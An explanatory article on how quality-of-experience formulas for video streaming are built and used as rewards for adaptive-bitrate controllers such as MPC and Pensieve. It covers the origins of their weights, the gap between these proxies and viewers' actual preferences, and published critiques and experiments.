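# Video-streaming experience formulas as rewards, and where they part from what viewers want

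## What does a streaming experience formula stand for?

A streaming experience formula is a short calculation that turns a record of how a video played into a single number, which stands for how good the playback was for the viewer. Engineers use these formulas to compare the programs that choose picture quality inside video players. Since 2015, most research on these programs has also used the formulas as goals, so that a program's only task is to make the number as large as possible.

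A streaming experience formula stands for quality of experience (QoE), which the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines as the degree of delight or annoyance a person feels with a service. Network logs don't record that feeling, so a formula has to estimate it from what they do record, which is how many bits arrived, when they arrived and how long the picture froze.

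### How a player fetches video

A streaming service cannot know how fast a viewer's connection will be from one minute to the next, so it prepares for several speeds. It cuts the video into chunks and stores each chunk in several versions with different bitrates, meaning more or fewer bits for each second of video, which together form a ladder. Chunks are typically two to six seconds long, according to *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), which reports on Puffer, a public television-streaming experiment. The test video in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) had 48 chunks of about four seconds each and a ladder of six rungs, at 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). An adaptive bitrate (ABR) controller, usually a program in the player, picks a rung for each chunk in turn.

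Video that has arrived but not yet played waits in the buffer, which engineers measure in seconds. Playback drains the buffer at one second per second, while each finished download adds a whole chunk at a stroke. When a download outlasts the buffer, the player runs out of video and the picture freezes until the chunk is complete. That pause is a stall, also called rebuffering. Write B for the seconds in the buffer when a download starts, T for the seconds the download takes and L for the length of the chunk. Then

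$$\text{stall} = \max(T - B,\ 0), \qquad B_{\text{new}} = \max(B - T,\ 0) + L$$

Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds, the next chunk is 4 seconds long and the network delivers a steady 1,500 kbps. Three of the rungs then lead to these results:

| Bitrate chosen | Size of chunk | Download time | Stall | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 kbps | 4,800 kilobits | 3.2 s | none | 5.8 s |
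| 1,850 kbps | 7,400 kilobits | 4.9 s | none | 4.1 s |
| 2,850 kbps | 11,400 kilobits | 7.6 s | 2.6 s | 4.0 s |

Choosing 1,850 kbps is safe for this chunk, but it shrinks the buffer by nearly a second. If the controller repeats the choice at the same network speed, the next download outlasts the buffer by about 0.9 seconds and playback stalls. A choice can therefore cause a stall one or more chunks later. A controller can't guard against this by storing unlimited video, because players cap the buffer. Mao and colleagues allowed 60 seconds, and Puffer, which carries live television, allowed 15.

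### The linear formula

A controller that always took the lowest rung would almost never stall, and its viewers would watch a blur. One that always took the highest would show a fine picture between freezes. To settle such trades, researchers put everything on one scale. The version that Mao and colleagues took over from MPC, an earlier controller that plans several chunks ahead, is

$$\text{QoE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} q(R_n) \;-\; \mu \sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n \;-\; \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \left| q(R_{n+1}) - q(R_n) \right|$$

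Here N is the number of chunks and Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n. The function q converts a bitrate into quality points; in the simplest case it is just the bitrate in megabits per second. Tₙ now means the seconds of stall that chunk n causes, and μ is the number of points subtracted for each of those seconds. The last sum is the smoothness penalty, which subtracts points whenever quality rises or falls between neighbouring chunks. This is the linear formula. Its weights set how much of one good, such as quality, a controller should give up for another, such as fewer stalls.

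In the worked example, the previous chunk was at 1,850 kbps, and the formula gives 1.85 points for staying on that rung. Dropping to 1,200 kbps scores 1.20 minus 0.65 for the change, or 0.55. Climbing to 2,850 kbps scores 2.85 minus 1.00 for the change and another 2.6 × μ for the stall. Even without the stall, climbing would score 1.85, the same as staying, because the smoothness penalty cancels the extra quality. A step up raises the total score only if the controller can hold the higher rung for at least one more chunk, so it has to plan ahead to score well.

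Variants differ mostly in q and in the weights. Some researchers take the logarithm of the bitrate, reasoning that viewers notice an extra megabit less when they already have several. Yan and colleagues replaced bitrate with SSIM, a picture-quality score that compares a compressed frame with the original. *Generative Flow Networks for Personalized Multimedia Systems* (2025), a paper on short-video feeds, gives each of the three terms its own weight and describes the result as widely adopted. The formula is also used well beyond films and television. *Training-Free Adaptive 360-degree Video Streaming via Semantic Potential Fields* (2026) uses it to guide panoramic video streaming for people operating machines remotely, with a fourth penalty for poor quality in the part of the scene the operator is looking at.

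*Generative Flow Networks for Personalized Multimedia Systems* acknowledges in a footnote that what it calls quality of experience (QoE) could also be called "quality of service", the older term for measured properties of delivery, because some definitions reserve QoE for perception alone. The distinction matters because the formula is named for what viewers feel but is calculated entirely from logged data.

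### From the log to what the viewer wants

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the outcome that matters. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, applies the word to the components of the linear formula and calls weighted sums of them the dominant approach. In practice, researchers use a chain of proxies. They calculate the formula from network measurements, then treat its score as a guide to the ratings people would give, the ratings as a guide to what people will do at home, and behaviour at home as a guide to what the viewer, or the service, wants. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others are sound. Some studies skip the ratings and use the formula to predict behaviour directly.

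Bitrate is an imperfect measure of the picture quality viewers see. Encoders commonly use more bits for some chunks than for others within the same version, and Yan and colleagues show that picture quality also varies from chunk to chunk within a version. They found in 2019 that the controllers aiming at average SSIM delivered better pictures per byte than the learned controller Pensieve, which aimed at bitrate. The 2026 work on panoramic video still computes its quality term from the logarithm of bitrate. Measured network speed can also be misleading. When Mao and colleagues played a video over an emulated link of constant capacity, the low-bitrate versions recorded lower speeds because the connection fell idle between small downloads and restarted slowly. A speed log may therefore partly reflect an earlier controller's choices.

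Even with perfect measurements, the formula may disagree with people's opinions. Researchers usually collect these opinions by asking a panel to rate clips, often from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A clip's average rating is its mean opinion score (MOS). The linear formula treats a second of stalling as equally bad in the opening scene or the last, as a lone interruption or the fifth, and for every viewer. Mao and colleagues noted that preferences vary considerably between people, so they tested three versions of q. MOS has limits too. Panels tend to use the whole scale whatever range of quality they see, so a 3.8 in one experiment may not represent the same quality as a 3.8 in another.

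What viewers say about a video can also differ from what they do. Their behaviour is usually called engagement, mainly how long they watch and when they leave. Large services prefer it to ratings because, as Jia and colleagues note, asking people to rate a video disturbs the viewing. They work mainly with the exit rate, the probability that a viewer leaves during a given chunk, because it responds to events within a session, whereas one person's daily watch time varies for reasons unrelated to playback. But a panel member rates the clip in front of them, while someone at home may tolerate a very poor picture to watch a cup final, or leave a flawless stream because the film is dull.

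*Should I stay or should I go* (2019), a study of YouTube viewing, tried to exclude viewers who left out of boredom. It first looked at videos that people had watched more than halfway, then lowered the threshold to 20% to see whether the trends held. This is a sensible precaution, but such a cut-off also discards viewers whom bad playback drove away early.

### Watch time is a proxy too

Several experiments changed how long people watched without changing how the video was delivered. This is evidence against treating viewing behaviour as a direct measure of what people want.

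How long people watch depends partly on habit. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 fairly heavy Netflix users in the United States to switch off autoplay, the feature that starts the next episode automatically, or to leave it on for 10 to 17 days. Switching it off cut viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes. The sample is small and leaves out light users, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. Still, a formula computed from bitrate, stalls and quality changes has no term for autoplay. The choice of content also affects viewing time. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experimental video platform on which researchers held the home feed, the pool of videos and the interface constant and varied only the recommendations beside each video. Recommending similar videos lengthened sessions, and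 of the four measures tracked, total watch time changed most.

Video also sometimes plays with nobody watching. On televisions, Netflix asks whether anyone is still watching after three episodes and 90 minutes without interruption. The Australian broadcaster SBS shows a similar prompt after about four hours. According to SBS's *When Will The Message Appear?*, the country's official audience-measurement provider requires it. A 2022 study by the advertising group GroupM and the measurement firm iSpot.tv found that 8% to 10% of streamed advertisements played while the television was off, according to TV Technology's *GroupM, iSpot.tv Study Finds 8%-10% of CTV Ads Delivered When the TV Is Off*. The share was 17% on external devices such as dongles and consoles, and almost zero in apps built into the television. Because these figures count advertisements, they give only a rough idea of the share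 of viewing time affected.

Attentive viewing raises a harder problem, since people sometimes watch more than they would like to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person as having an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and count only the forward-looking side's satisfaction. Suppose, for illustration, that a person wants to watch ten videos on average, that each video is worth 1.5 points until they have had enough and nothing afterwards, and that the alternative use of the time is always worth 1 point per video. Without impulse, the session lasts ten videos on average and leaves the person 5 points better off. If impulse pulls them into the next video with probability 0.8 each time, the average session grows to 14 videos and the benefit shrinks to 1 point. At a probability of 0.9, the session averages 19 videos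 and leaves them 4 points worse off than doing something else. Someone who foresees this stays away entirely, but a platform that tracked only session length would have seen improvement until the user quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy. Actual services have other goals, which can conflict with the viewer's. The 2025 short-video paper, for instance, subtracts the cost of bandwidth from the experience score before optimising, so its controller would accept a somewhat worse picture if that saved enough data.

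### How the formula becomes a reward

A controller's policy is the rule it uses to choose a bitrate based on what it observes. Engineers can write the rule by hand, for example "take the top rung when the buffer exceeds 15 seconds", or derive it from the formula. MPC derives it by forecasting network speed and searching for the sequence of choices that would score best over the next few chunks. With six rungs and five chunks, there are 7,776 possible sequences, few enough to check them all before each download.

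Pensieve instead learns its policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts itself to collect more. Here the reward is the linear formula's score for the chunk just downloaded. Before each choice, a neural network receives recent network speeds and download times, the sizes of the next chunk's versions, the buffer level, the last bitrate and the number of chunks left, and assigns a probability to each available bitrate. Training makes a choice more likely in similar situations if it leads to a higher total score than the program estimated, and less likely if the total is lower. In that total, each chunk's reward counts 1% less than the one before it.

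All this happens in trace-driven simulation, where the program runs on recorded network speeds instead of a live connection. The simulator of Mao and colleagues uses the buffer arithmetic above to simulate 100 hours of video in ten minutes. This speed makes training practical, but no viewer takes part, so the policy can learn about people's tastes only through q, μ and the smoothness penalty.

This creates a risk of over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the real outcome stops improving or gets worse. Session length is such a proxy in the example of the impulsive viewer. Similarly, a streaming controller might choose bitrates so high that a phone screen cannot show the extra detail, even though this causes an occasional stall. Whether real controllers do this is an empirical question.

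### Two ways to check a formula

Researchers have gathered that evidence with two kinds of test. In a prediction test, they compute the formula for existing recordings and check how well the scores match viewers' ratings or departures. In an optimisation test, they build a policy to maximise the formula, use it to stream video to viewers, and check whether the outcome is better than under another policy.

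A formula that predicts viewers' responses well may still work poorly as a reward to optimise. If a tenth of the recordings in a collection stall badly, almost any formula that penalises stalls will correlate with ratings across the whole set, because everybody dislikes those recordings. A capable controller removes most of those stalls and then has to choose among decent sessions, and the correlation may reveal very little about which of these viewers prefer. Optimisation also favours whatever scores well, including playback patterns that hardly occur in the recordings. Conversely, a formula may predict individual departures poorly, because content causes most of them, and still push a controller in the right direction.

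Jia and colleagues analysed playback logs and ran an experiment on Kuaishou. In 1.5 million logged sessions, viewers left more often after stalls, after quality changes and at lower quality, which is consistent with each term of the linear formula. The experiment ran three controllers side by side for five days: the existing production version, one tuned for picture quality and one tuned for fewer stalls. The one tuned for fewer stalls had the highest formula score, but total watch time showed no statistically significant difference among the three. That result is not strong evidence against the formula. The controllers differed by only about 0.5% in picture quality and at most about 2% in stall time, on a platform where over 90% of users see no stall in a day, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from such small differences.

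By contrast, in Puffer's 2019 experiment, viewers randomly assigned to a controller called Fugu stayed 10% to 20% longer on average than viewers assigned to other controllers. Fugu plans for an SSIM-based formula using a learned forecast of download times. The whole difference came from sessions of more than two and a half hours, and Yan and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand it. They also found that even with 1.75 years of video per controller, the 95% confidence interval on the share of time spent stalled extended between 10% and 17% either side of the average.

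Many published comparisons are neither kind of test. Mao and colleagues reported in 2017 that Pensieve beat the best existing controllers by 12% to 25%, as measured by the same formula they had trained it on. Such gains show that the optimiser works, but not whether viewers were better off. In the Kuaishou trial of 2025, for example, the highest score brought no detectable gain in watch time.

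## Where did the weights come from, and what trades do they imply?

By 2000, telephone engineers had a standard way to estimate callers' satisfaction from measurements of the line. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes it as the E-model, and planners use it to check a network design before anyone makes a call. Its main output, according to ITU's *The E-model* (2015), is a single rating of transmission quality:

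$$R = R_o - I_s - I_d - I_{e,\text{eff}} + A$$

The calculation starts from Rₒ, which reflects how clearly speech stands out from noise. It subtracts points for faults that accompany the speech signal (Iₛ), for delay and echo (I_d), and for distortion from low-bitrate codecs and lost packets (Iₑ,eff). It then adds some points back (A), because people tolerate more faults when a service has other advantages, such as being usable on the move. The ITU publishes a table of the points to subtract for each speech codec.

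Suppose echo lowers a call's rating, R, by 10 points and the codec lowers it by 15. Together they lower it by 25, and the codec's deduction is the same with or without echo. *On Additive and Multiplicative QoS-QoE Models for Multiple QoS Parameters* (Hoßfeld, Skorin-Kapov and colleagues, 2016) traces this idea, that separate faults add up on a psychological scale, to a model by the Japanese telephone company NTT. The paper cites experiments in which packet loss and other faults did roughly add up, although line noise partly masked the damage from lost packets. The ITU lists conditions in which planners must use the model with caution. Planners can at least convert R into an estimated opinion score, so they can estimate how a 15-point deduction would probably change listeners' ratings.

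### Two curves for one fault at a time

Adding faults together leaves open how much a given amount of each should cost. One answer comes from the Weber-Fechner law in psychology, which relates the size of a physical stimulus to how strong it feels. Reichl, Egger and colleagues (2010), in *The Logarithmic Nature of QoE and the Role of the Weber-Fechner Law*, brought it to network services. If people notice proportional changes, a small change dS in a stimulus S changes the perceived intensity P by k·dS/S, and adding up those changes gives a logarithm:

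$$P = k \ln\frac{S}{S_0}$$

where S₀ is the weakest stimulus that registers at all. With bitrate as the stimulus, going from 0.5 to 1 megabit per second (Mbps) would improve the picture as much as going from 4 to 8. The law has limits even for simpler stimuli. In a thesis on delay, Egger, in *QoE Analysis for Interactive Internet Applications in the Presence of Delay*, found that the logarithm fitted ratings of waiting time for file downloads and simple web browsing, but had to reject it for complex browsing.

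The other curve is exponential. Fiedler, Hoßfeld and Tran-Gia proposed it in 2010 under the name IQX, for the exponential interdependency of quality of experience and quality of service. They assumed that an extra fault hurts in proportion to how good the experience still is. If Q is the experience and x the amount of the fault, then

$$\frac{dQ}{dx} = -\beta Q \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = \alpha e^{-\beta x}$$

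where α is the experience without the fault and β sets how fast it declines. If each stall removes a third of what is left, for example, satisfaction falls from 90 to 60 and then to 40, so the second stall costs less than the first. Under Weber-Fechner, sensitivity depends on how strong the stimulus already is; under IQX, it depends on how satisfied the person still is.

### From MPC to Pensieve

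Yin and colleagues published MPC, the controller that plans several chunks ahead, in 2015. Its formula has the E-model's additive shape. It is the linear formula given earlier with two additions: a weight λ on the smoothness penalty, and a deduction of μₛ points for each second of start-up delay, the wait before playback begins. Yin and colleagues measured quality as bitrate in kbps and compared three sets of weights:

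| Preference | λ | μ | μₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Avoid instability | 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Avoid rebuffering | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The MPC paper offered its sets of weights as examples of what different viewers might care about and did not estimate them from viewers. Peroni and Gorinsky (2024), in *Quality of Experience in Video Streaming*, point out that the paper introduced the formula without testing it on people and did not validate its linear form or its choice of components. In the balanced set, a second of stalling subtracts 3,000 points, the same as the score of a chunk at the highest bitrate in the MPC tests.

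In 2017, Pensieve's designers kept the structure, fixed λ at 1 and dropped the start-up term. They gave a reason for each of their three versions of q. They took the linear version, where q is the bitrate in Mbps, from MPC. They took the logarithmic version, q = ln(R/R_min), where R_min is the lowest bitrate on the ladder, from BOLA, a controller that decides from the buffer level alone. This version reflects the diminishing value of extra megabits. The high-definition version is for people who strongly prefer HD, and it scores the three lower bitrates 1, 2 and 3 and the three higher ones 12, 15 and 20.

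*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* gives no reason for its stall weights of 4.3, 2.66 and 8. The weight 4.3 is the linear score of the top rung, 4.3 Mbps, and 2.66 is that rung's logarithmic score, since ln(4,300/300) ≈ 2.66. So in both versions, as in MPC's balanced set, one second of stalling cancels the score of one chunk at the top bitrate. This convention is based on the bitrate ladder rather than on viewers' preferences. The high-definition version doesn't follow it, since its stall weight is 8 and its top score is 20.

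### What a second of stalling buys

Weights are easier to judge as exchange rates between one good and another. Take five four-second chunks on Pensieve's ladder. One session plays steadily at 1.85 Mbps without interruption. The other plays at 4.3 Mbps, but stalls once for 2.5 seconds. Neither changes quality, so the smoothness penalty is zero. The linear version gives the first session 5 × 1.85 = 9.25 points and the second 5 × 4.3 − 2.5 × 4.3 = 10.75. The logarithmic version reverses the order:

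| Version of q | Steady 1.85 Mbps | 4.3 Mbps with a 2.5 s stall | Stall length at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.25 | 10.75 | 2.8 s |
| Logarithmic | 9.10 | 6.66 | 1.6 s |
| High-definition | 60 | 80 | 5.0 s |

Scores are comparable only within a row. A controller that maximised the linear version would choose the sharper picture despite the 2.5-second freeze, while one that maximised the logarithmic version would avoid the freeze. Switching between MPC's sets of weights also reverses the ranking, even with the same q. With the balanced penalty of 3 points per second of rebuffering (with bitrate in Mbps), the interrupted session scores 14.00 and the other scores 9.25. With the "avoid rebuffering" penalty of 6 points per second, the interrupted session drops to 6.50 and ranks below the other.

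A 2.5-second stall is long, though. Peroni and Gorinsky examined 1,000 short sessions that researchers had simulated from recorded network speeds. Most stalls lasted under half a second, and few lasted more than two seconds. For a half-second stall, all three of Pensieve's versions score the sharper session higher. The choice of q therefore matters in this example only for longer stalls, which are rarer but also the ones viewers are most likely to remember.

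The price of a stall also depends on the rung where the viewer starts. The next table shows how many seconds of improved picture it takes to make up for one second of stalling, leaving aside the penalty for the change itself:

| Improvement | Linear | Logarithmic | High-definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 750 kbps | 38 s | 12 s | 32 s |
| 1,200 to 1,850 kbps | 26 s | 25 s | 4 s |
| 1,850 to 4,300 kbps | 7 s | 13 s | 4 s |

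For a viewer watching blurry video at 300 kbps, the linear version requires 38 seconds of a better picture to justify risking one second of stalling. The logarithmic version requires 12 seconds. In the high-definition version, a chunk's score jumps by nine points between 1,200 and 1,850 kbps.

The smoothness weight, λ, also implies a trade, and a simpler one. When a controller moves up to a higher quality and stays there, the extra quality takes λ chunks to offset the penalty, however large the step. If it later drops back to the original level, it incurs the penalty again, so the higher quality must last 2λ chunks to offset both. With four-second chunks, that means 8 seconds in Pensieve's formula and 24 seconds with MPC's "avoid instability" weights.

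All these figures depend on chunk length, because the formula counts quality once per chunk but stalls by the second. Cutting the same video into shorter chunks reduces the penalty for stalls relative to the reward for quality. With two-second chunks, the 20 seconds in the example contain ten chunks instead of five. The logarithmic version then gives about 18.2 points to the steady session and 20.0 to the interrupted one, which reverses their ranking even though the viewer would see exactly the same thing. Weights chosen for one chunk length therefore need rescaling for another.

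### What the sum takes for granted

When the terms are added, enough of one good can always make up for a lack of another. Pensieve's linear version subtracts 258 points for a one-minute freeze, which about seven minutes at 4.3 Mbps instead of 1.85 Mbps would offset. Few people would sit through a freeze that long. If separate scores are multiplied instead, one very low score pulls down the whole result.

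Hoßfeld and colleagues give a more precise argument for multiplying the scores. Let Q₁ = e^(−βx) be satisfaction after x units of stalling, and Q₂ satisfaction with the start-up delay. In a weighted sum w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂, additional stalling changes the total at a rate of −βw₁Q₁. This rate doesn't depend on Q₂, so a further stall does the same damage however good or bad the start-up was. In the product Q₁Q₂, the rate is −βQ₁Q₂, which shrinks in size as the overall experience gets worse, as IQX requires. If IQX holds for the whole experience, the scores should therefore multiply. That is a big assumption, and Hoßfeld and colleagues were clear that nobody had yet run the studies of joint effects needed to test it. The streaming formula subtracts a fixed penalty for each second of stalling, which puts it even further from IQX than their weighted sum.

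Charging by the second also makes one 2.5-second stall equal to five half-second ones. Hoßfeld and colleagues use a model, fitted to ratings, in which experience depends on the number of stalls N and their average length L:

$$Q = e^{-(\alpha L N + \beta N)}$$

Here α and β are fitted constants. The product LN is the total stall time, which is 2.5 seconds in both cases, but the βN term is five times as large for the five short stalls. The number of stalls was the dominant influence in that model. A controller trained on the linear formula gets no reward for merging several short stalls into one longer one, even where viewers might prefer it.

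The order of events doesn't affect the sum either. Reversing a whole session leaves the quality points, the stall seconds and the sizes of the changes the same, so the score doesn't change. A film that starts blurred and sharpens therefore scores the same as one that starts sharp and deteriorates in the reverse order. In the linear version, the penalty for dropping from 2,850 to 1,200 kbps is 1.65 points, whether the drop happens at once or with a stop at 1,850. Rating studies would be needed to find out whether order matters to viewers.

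The same weights also apply to every viewer who gets the resulting controller. In the five-chunk example, one viewer may agree with the linear version and another with the logarithmic one. A single μ averaged from their preferences would give at least one of them the wrong trade between video quality and stalling in some cases.

The sum leaves out some things, of which start-up delay is the least worrying. Hoßfeld and colleagues cite evidence that it has only a limited effect on experience, unlike stalls, so MPC probably penalized it too heavily by weighting a second of waiting the same as a second of stalling. Dropping the term errs in the other direction, because unless the simulator counts the initial wait as a stall, a controller can start with a large, slow chunk and incur no penalty for the delay.

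Data use is a bigger omission for anyone with a monthly allowance. An hour of video uses about 1.9 gigabytes at 4.3 Mbps and 0.8 at 1.85 Mbps, and the linear formula rewards the higher bitrate. In *Adaptive Bitrate Streaming Over Cellular Networks*, Qin (2021) let users set a target quality and designed two schemes to stay near it. The schemes used data far more efficiently than existing controllers and stalled less. A user content with medium quality gains nothing from the extra data, but the linear formula gives a controller a lower score for saving it. Qin also found players that paired very poor video with very good audio, a mismatch the formula has no term for.

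### The 2024 critique

Peroni and Gorinsky object as much to what researchers did with the formula as to the formula itself. After MPC and Pensieve succeeded, other researchers proposed improved versions, mostly by replacing bitrate with a better picture-quality score, but they didn't question the linear form. The critique therefore applies to these later versions too, including some with good measures of picture quality.

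They also object that nobody can tell what a score means. In Pensieve's published results, linear scores run from about −0.5 to 3 and high-definition scores from −1 to 15, and neither range corresponds to the familiar scale from "bad" to "excellent". Percentage gains are especially hard to interpret. When scores are near zero, an improvement too small for anyone to notice can register as 100% or 1,000%. Even far from zero, the percentage depends on an arbitrary starting point. In the five-chunk example, the steady session scores 37% higher than the interrupted one under the logarithmic version. If q measured bitrate against 150 kbps instead of 300, every chunk would gain the same 0.69 points and the lead would shrink to 24%, even though the gap in points would stay the same.

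A formula fitted to ratings can still fail outside the conditions of the fit. Peroni and Gorinsky fitted a line to ratings of seven-chunk clips, using the sum of a picture-quality score over the chunks. They then applied it to 43 four-chunk clips from a collection designed to span the range from bad to excellent. Because shorter clips have smaller sums, the line predicted scores below 1 for 39 of them on a scale from 1 to 100, including one of −14.4.

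Which controller wins also depends on the formula. Peroni and Gorinsky compared four controllers using ten formulas and recordings from Waterloo-IV, a collection of clips rated by viewers in a laboratory. They refitted eight of the formulas to 945 of the recordings and used the other two as published, then scored 81 further recordings for each controller. A simple rule based on measured network speed came first under five formulas, a rule based on the buffer under four, MPC under one, and Pensieve under none. Even under the linear formula, with its weights refitted to ratings, Pensieve scored an average of 37.6, while the other three scored between 53.6 and 58.9.

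Under nine of the ten formulas, the winner led the runner-up by less than 4%, and the comparison includes no margins of error. Pensieve trailed by much more under the refitted linear formula, which suggests that the weights used in training imply different trades from the weights that best fit the ratings. But clips of about 28 seconds, from nine recorded networks, are a narrow test of a controller meant for long sessions.

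Peroni and Gorinsky also warn against judging a controller by the same formula it was designed to maximise. Any systematic error in the formula passes into the controller and then raises its score, which puts controllers built without the formula at a disadvantage. They advise checking a new formula against people's ratings, using it only in the conditions for which it was built, and comparing controllers on several different formulas and on the separate ingredients. They also recommend asking viewers directly where feasible.

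### The yardstick in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept using the linear formula, as in the 2026 work on panoramic video. *SABR* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that first imitates an expert planner and then improves by reinforcement learning. It achieved a better average rank than Pensieve and two later learned controllers across collections of recorded network speeds. The linear formula was both the controller's reward and the basis for the ranking, a practice Peroni and Gorinsky warn against.

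Luo and colleagues set the stall penalty, μ, to 4.3 on Pensieve's old ladder and to 40 on a second ladder that rises to 40 Mbps, so a second of stalling counts more than nine times as much on the second ladder. There, it takes 64 seconds of video at 5 Mbps instead of 2.5 Mbps to make up for one second of stalling, compared with about 7 seconds at the old penalty. A viewer whose connection never gets near 40 Mbps would still get a far more cautious controller, because the penalty rose with a top bitrate they cannot reach.

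*Real-Time MPC for Adaptive Video Streaming*, a 2025 conference paper by Racanelli, Manfredi and colleagues, grades eight controllers by the linear formula, which it calls a commonly used metric. The paper justifies this choice by saying that the logarithmic and high-definition versions give very similar results. That may be true of averages over a thousand network recordings, but the versions could still make different trades in a particular session.

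Racanelli and colleagues' own controller plans with a different formula. They argue that an isolated change of quality can be worthwhile if it brings a clear improvement and the last change was some time ago, so they add a penalty for frequent changes over a recent window. An automatic search chose the weights. It set the penalty for a second of stalling at 0.33 points, which is less than one chunk gains by moving from 300 to 750 kbps. That weight makes sense as a control setting, but it makes little sense as an estimate of how much viewers mind stalling.

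For the grading formula, Racanelli and colleagues give λ = 4.3 and μ = 1 and attribute both values to the MPC paper, which uses neither in that role. Pensieve's stall weight is 4.3 and its smoothness weight is 1, so the two values may have been swapped in print. Taken literally, they would penalize a single step from 1,200 to 1,850 kbps as much as 2.8 seconds of stalling.

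## What do learned controllers do when trained on the formula?

A controller trained to maximise the linear formula may behave oddly because the odd behaviour scores highest, because training stopped short of the best policy, or because the simulator misrepresented how the network responds. Changing the formula's weights is the right fix only in the first case, where the formula itself is at fault. Researchers have examined Pensieve and similar controllers closely enough to identify the cause in several instances.

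### Planning five chunks ahead

MPC needs no training. Before each download, it forecasts the network speed as the harmonic mean of the last five download speeds, an average that gives slow downloads more weight. For speeds of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4 Mbps, the harmonic mean is 1.8 Mbps, while the ordinary average is 2.8. MPC then finds the best-scoring sequence for the next five chunks, fetches only the first chunk, and plans again. When Mao and colleagues tested MPC in 2017, a full search took at most 27 milliseconds.

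If its throughput forecast is too high, MPC drains the buffer and playback stalls. In the 2017 tests, it could then do worse than a simple rule that picks the highest bitrate below the forecast. A variant called RobustMPC therefore divides the forecast by one plus the largest relative error among its last five forecasts. If that error was 50%, a forecast of 1.8 Mbps becomes 1.2 Mbps.

This caution can keep bitrates needlessly low. On an artificial network that averaged about 4.5 Mbps but varied a lot, RobustMPC forecast only about 2 Mbps, so it never reached the high bitrates even though its buffer kept growing. An engineer who saw only the chosen bitrates might have blamed a heavy stall penalty instead of the low forecasts.

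MPC's plan of five four-second chunks covers 20 seconds of video. Video left in the buffer at the end of the plan adds nothing to the plan's score, so MPC gains little by saving video for later. This short horizon comes from the planner, since the formula adds up points over the whole session.

### Learning from simulated sessions

Pensieve replaces the forecast and the search with a neural network that receives, among other inputs, the speeds and download times of the last eight chunks. A second network, the critic, helps during training by estimating how much reward is still to come. After each chunk, the training program compares the result with the critic's estimate:

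$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the formula's score for the chunk, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates of future points before and after the download, and the discount γ is 0.99. Suppose the first estimate was 60 points and the controller chose a bitrate that scored 1.85. If the new estimate is 59, A is 1.85 + 58.41 − 60 = 0.26, and the choice was slightly better than estimated. If the download drained the buffer enough to lower the new estimate to 57, A is −1.72. The risk of a later stall can therefore lower A before any stall happens.

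The program then adjusts the policy network's parameters, θ, in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)\,A \;+\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta H$$

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen bitrate. A positive A raises that probability and a negative A lowers it. H measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the bitrates. Mao and colleagues added it so that Pensieve would keep trying different choices, and they reduced its weight, β, as training went on. With 16 simulated players running in parallel, training took about four hours.

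On recordings of American broadband connections, the learned policies scored 15.5% higher than RobustMPC on the linear version of the formula, 18.9% higher on the logarithmic version and 24.6% higher on the high-definition version. Much of the improvement came from less stalling.

Mao and colleagues also estimated how much Pensieve could still improve. It scored 9.6% to 14.3% below a planner that knew all future network speeds, which no real controller can know. In a simpler artificial network, they could calculate the best policy for a controller without that knowledge, and Pensieve came within 0.2% of it. This is good evidence that the training method can find the best policy in a simple setting. Recorded networks are more complicated, and later inspections showed that Pensieve had missed some points there.

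### Saving up for a sharp picture

The choice of reward changed how aggressively Pensieve chose high bitrates. Under the logarithmic version, raising an already high bitrate adds little reward, so the best strategy is to avoid high bitrates when a stall is likely. The linear version favors a more aggressive policy.

When trained on the high-definition version of the formula, Pensieve built up a large buffer on a slow mobile connection by fetching chunks at 300 kbps, the lowest bitrate. It then jumped to 1,850 kbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. With the same reward, RobustMPC kept a medium-sized buffer and chose bitrates between those two levels. It planned only 20 seconds ahead, and most of the benefit of building a large buffer came later than that.

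A calculation shows why Pensieve's strategy scores well. On a steady 1,000 kbps link, a chunk at 300 kbps downloads in 1.2 seconds and adds 2.8 seconds to the buffer, while a chunk at 1,850 kbps takes 7.4 seconds and removes 3.4. Starting with 5 seconds in the buffer, the controller can therefore fetch twelve chunks at 300 kbps and then ten at 1,850 without stalling. These 22 chunks score 132 points, minus 22 for the rise in bitrate and the later drop, for an average of 5 points per chunk. A controller that never reaches 1,850 kbps can average at most 3.

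The viewer watches 48 seconds of the worst picture to get 40 seconds of high definition. Better training would not remove this behaviour, because it follows from the nine-point jump in the reward between 1,200 and 1,850 kbps. Removing it would require changing the reward's weights. It is hardly a loophole, since Mao and colleagues described building up the buffer first as the right way to serve the high-definition enthusiasts they had in mind.

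### Two bitrates that Pensieve almost never picks

To see how Pensieve made its choices, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, converted its neural network into a decision tree, a set of branching questions that a person can read. They recorded Pensieve's choices in simulated sessions and fitted a tree to them, giving more weight to situations where a bad choice would lose many points. When the tree's choices led a session off course, they handed control back to Pensieve and recorded its choices as further examples. The final tree matched 84.3% of Pensieve's decisions, and its score was within 0.6% of Pensieve's.

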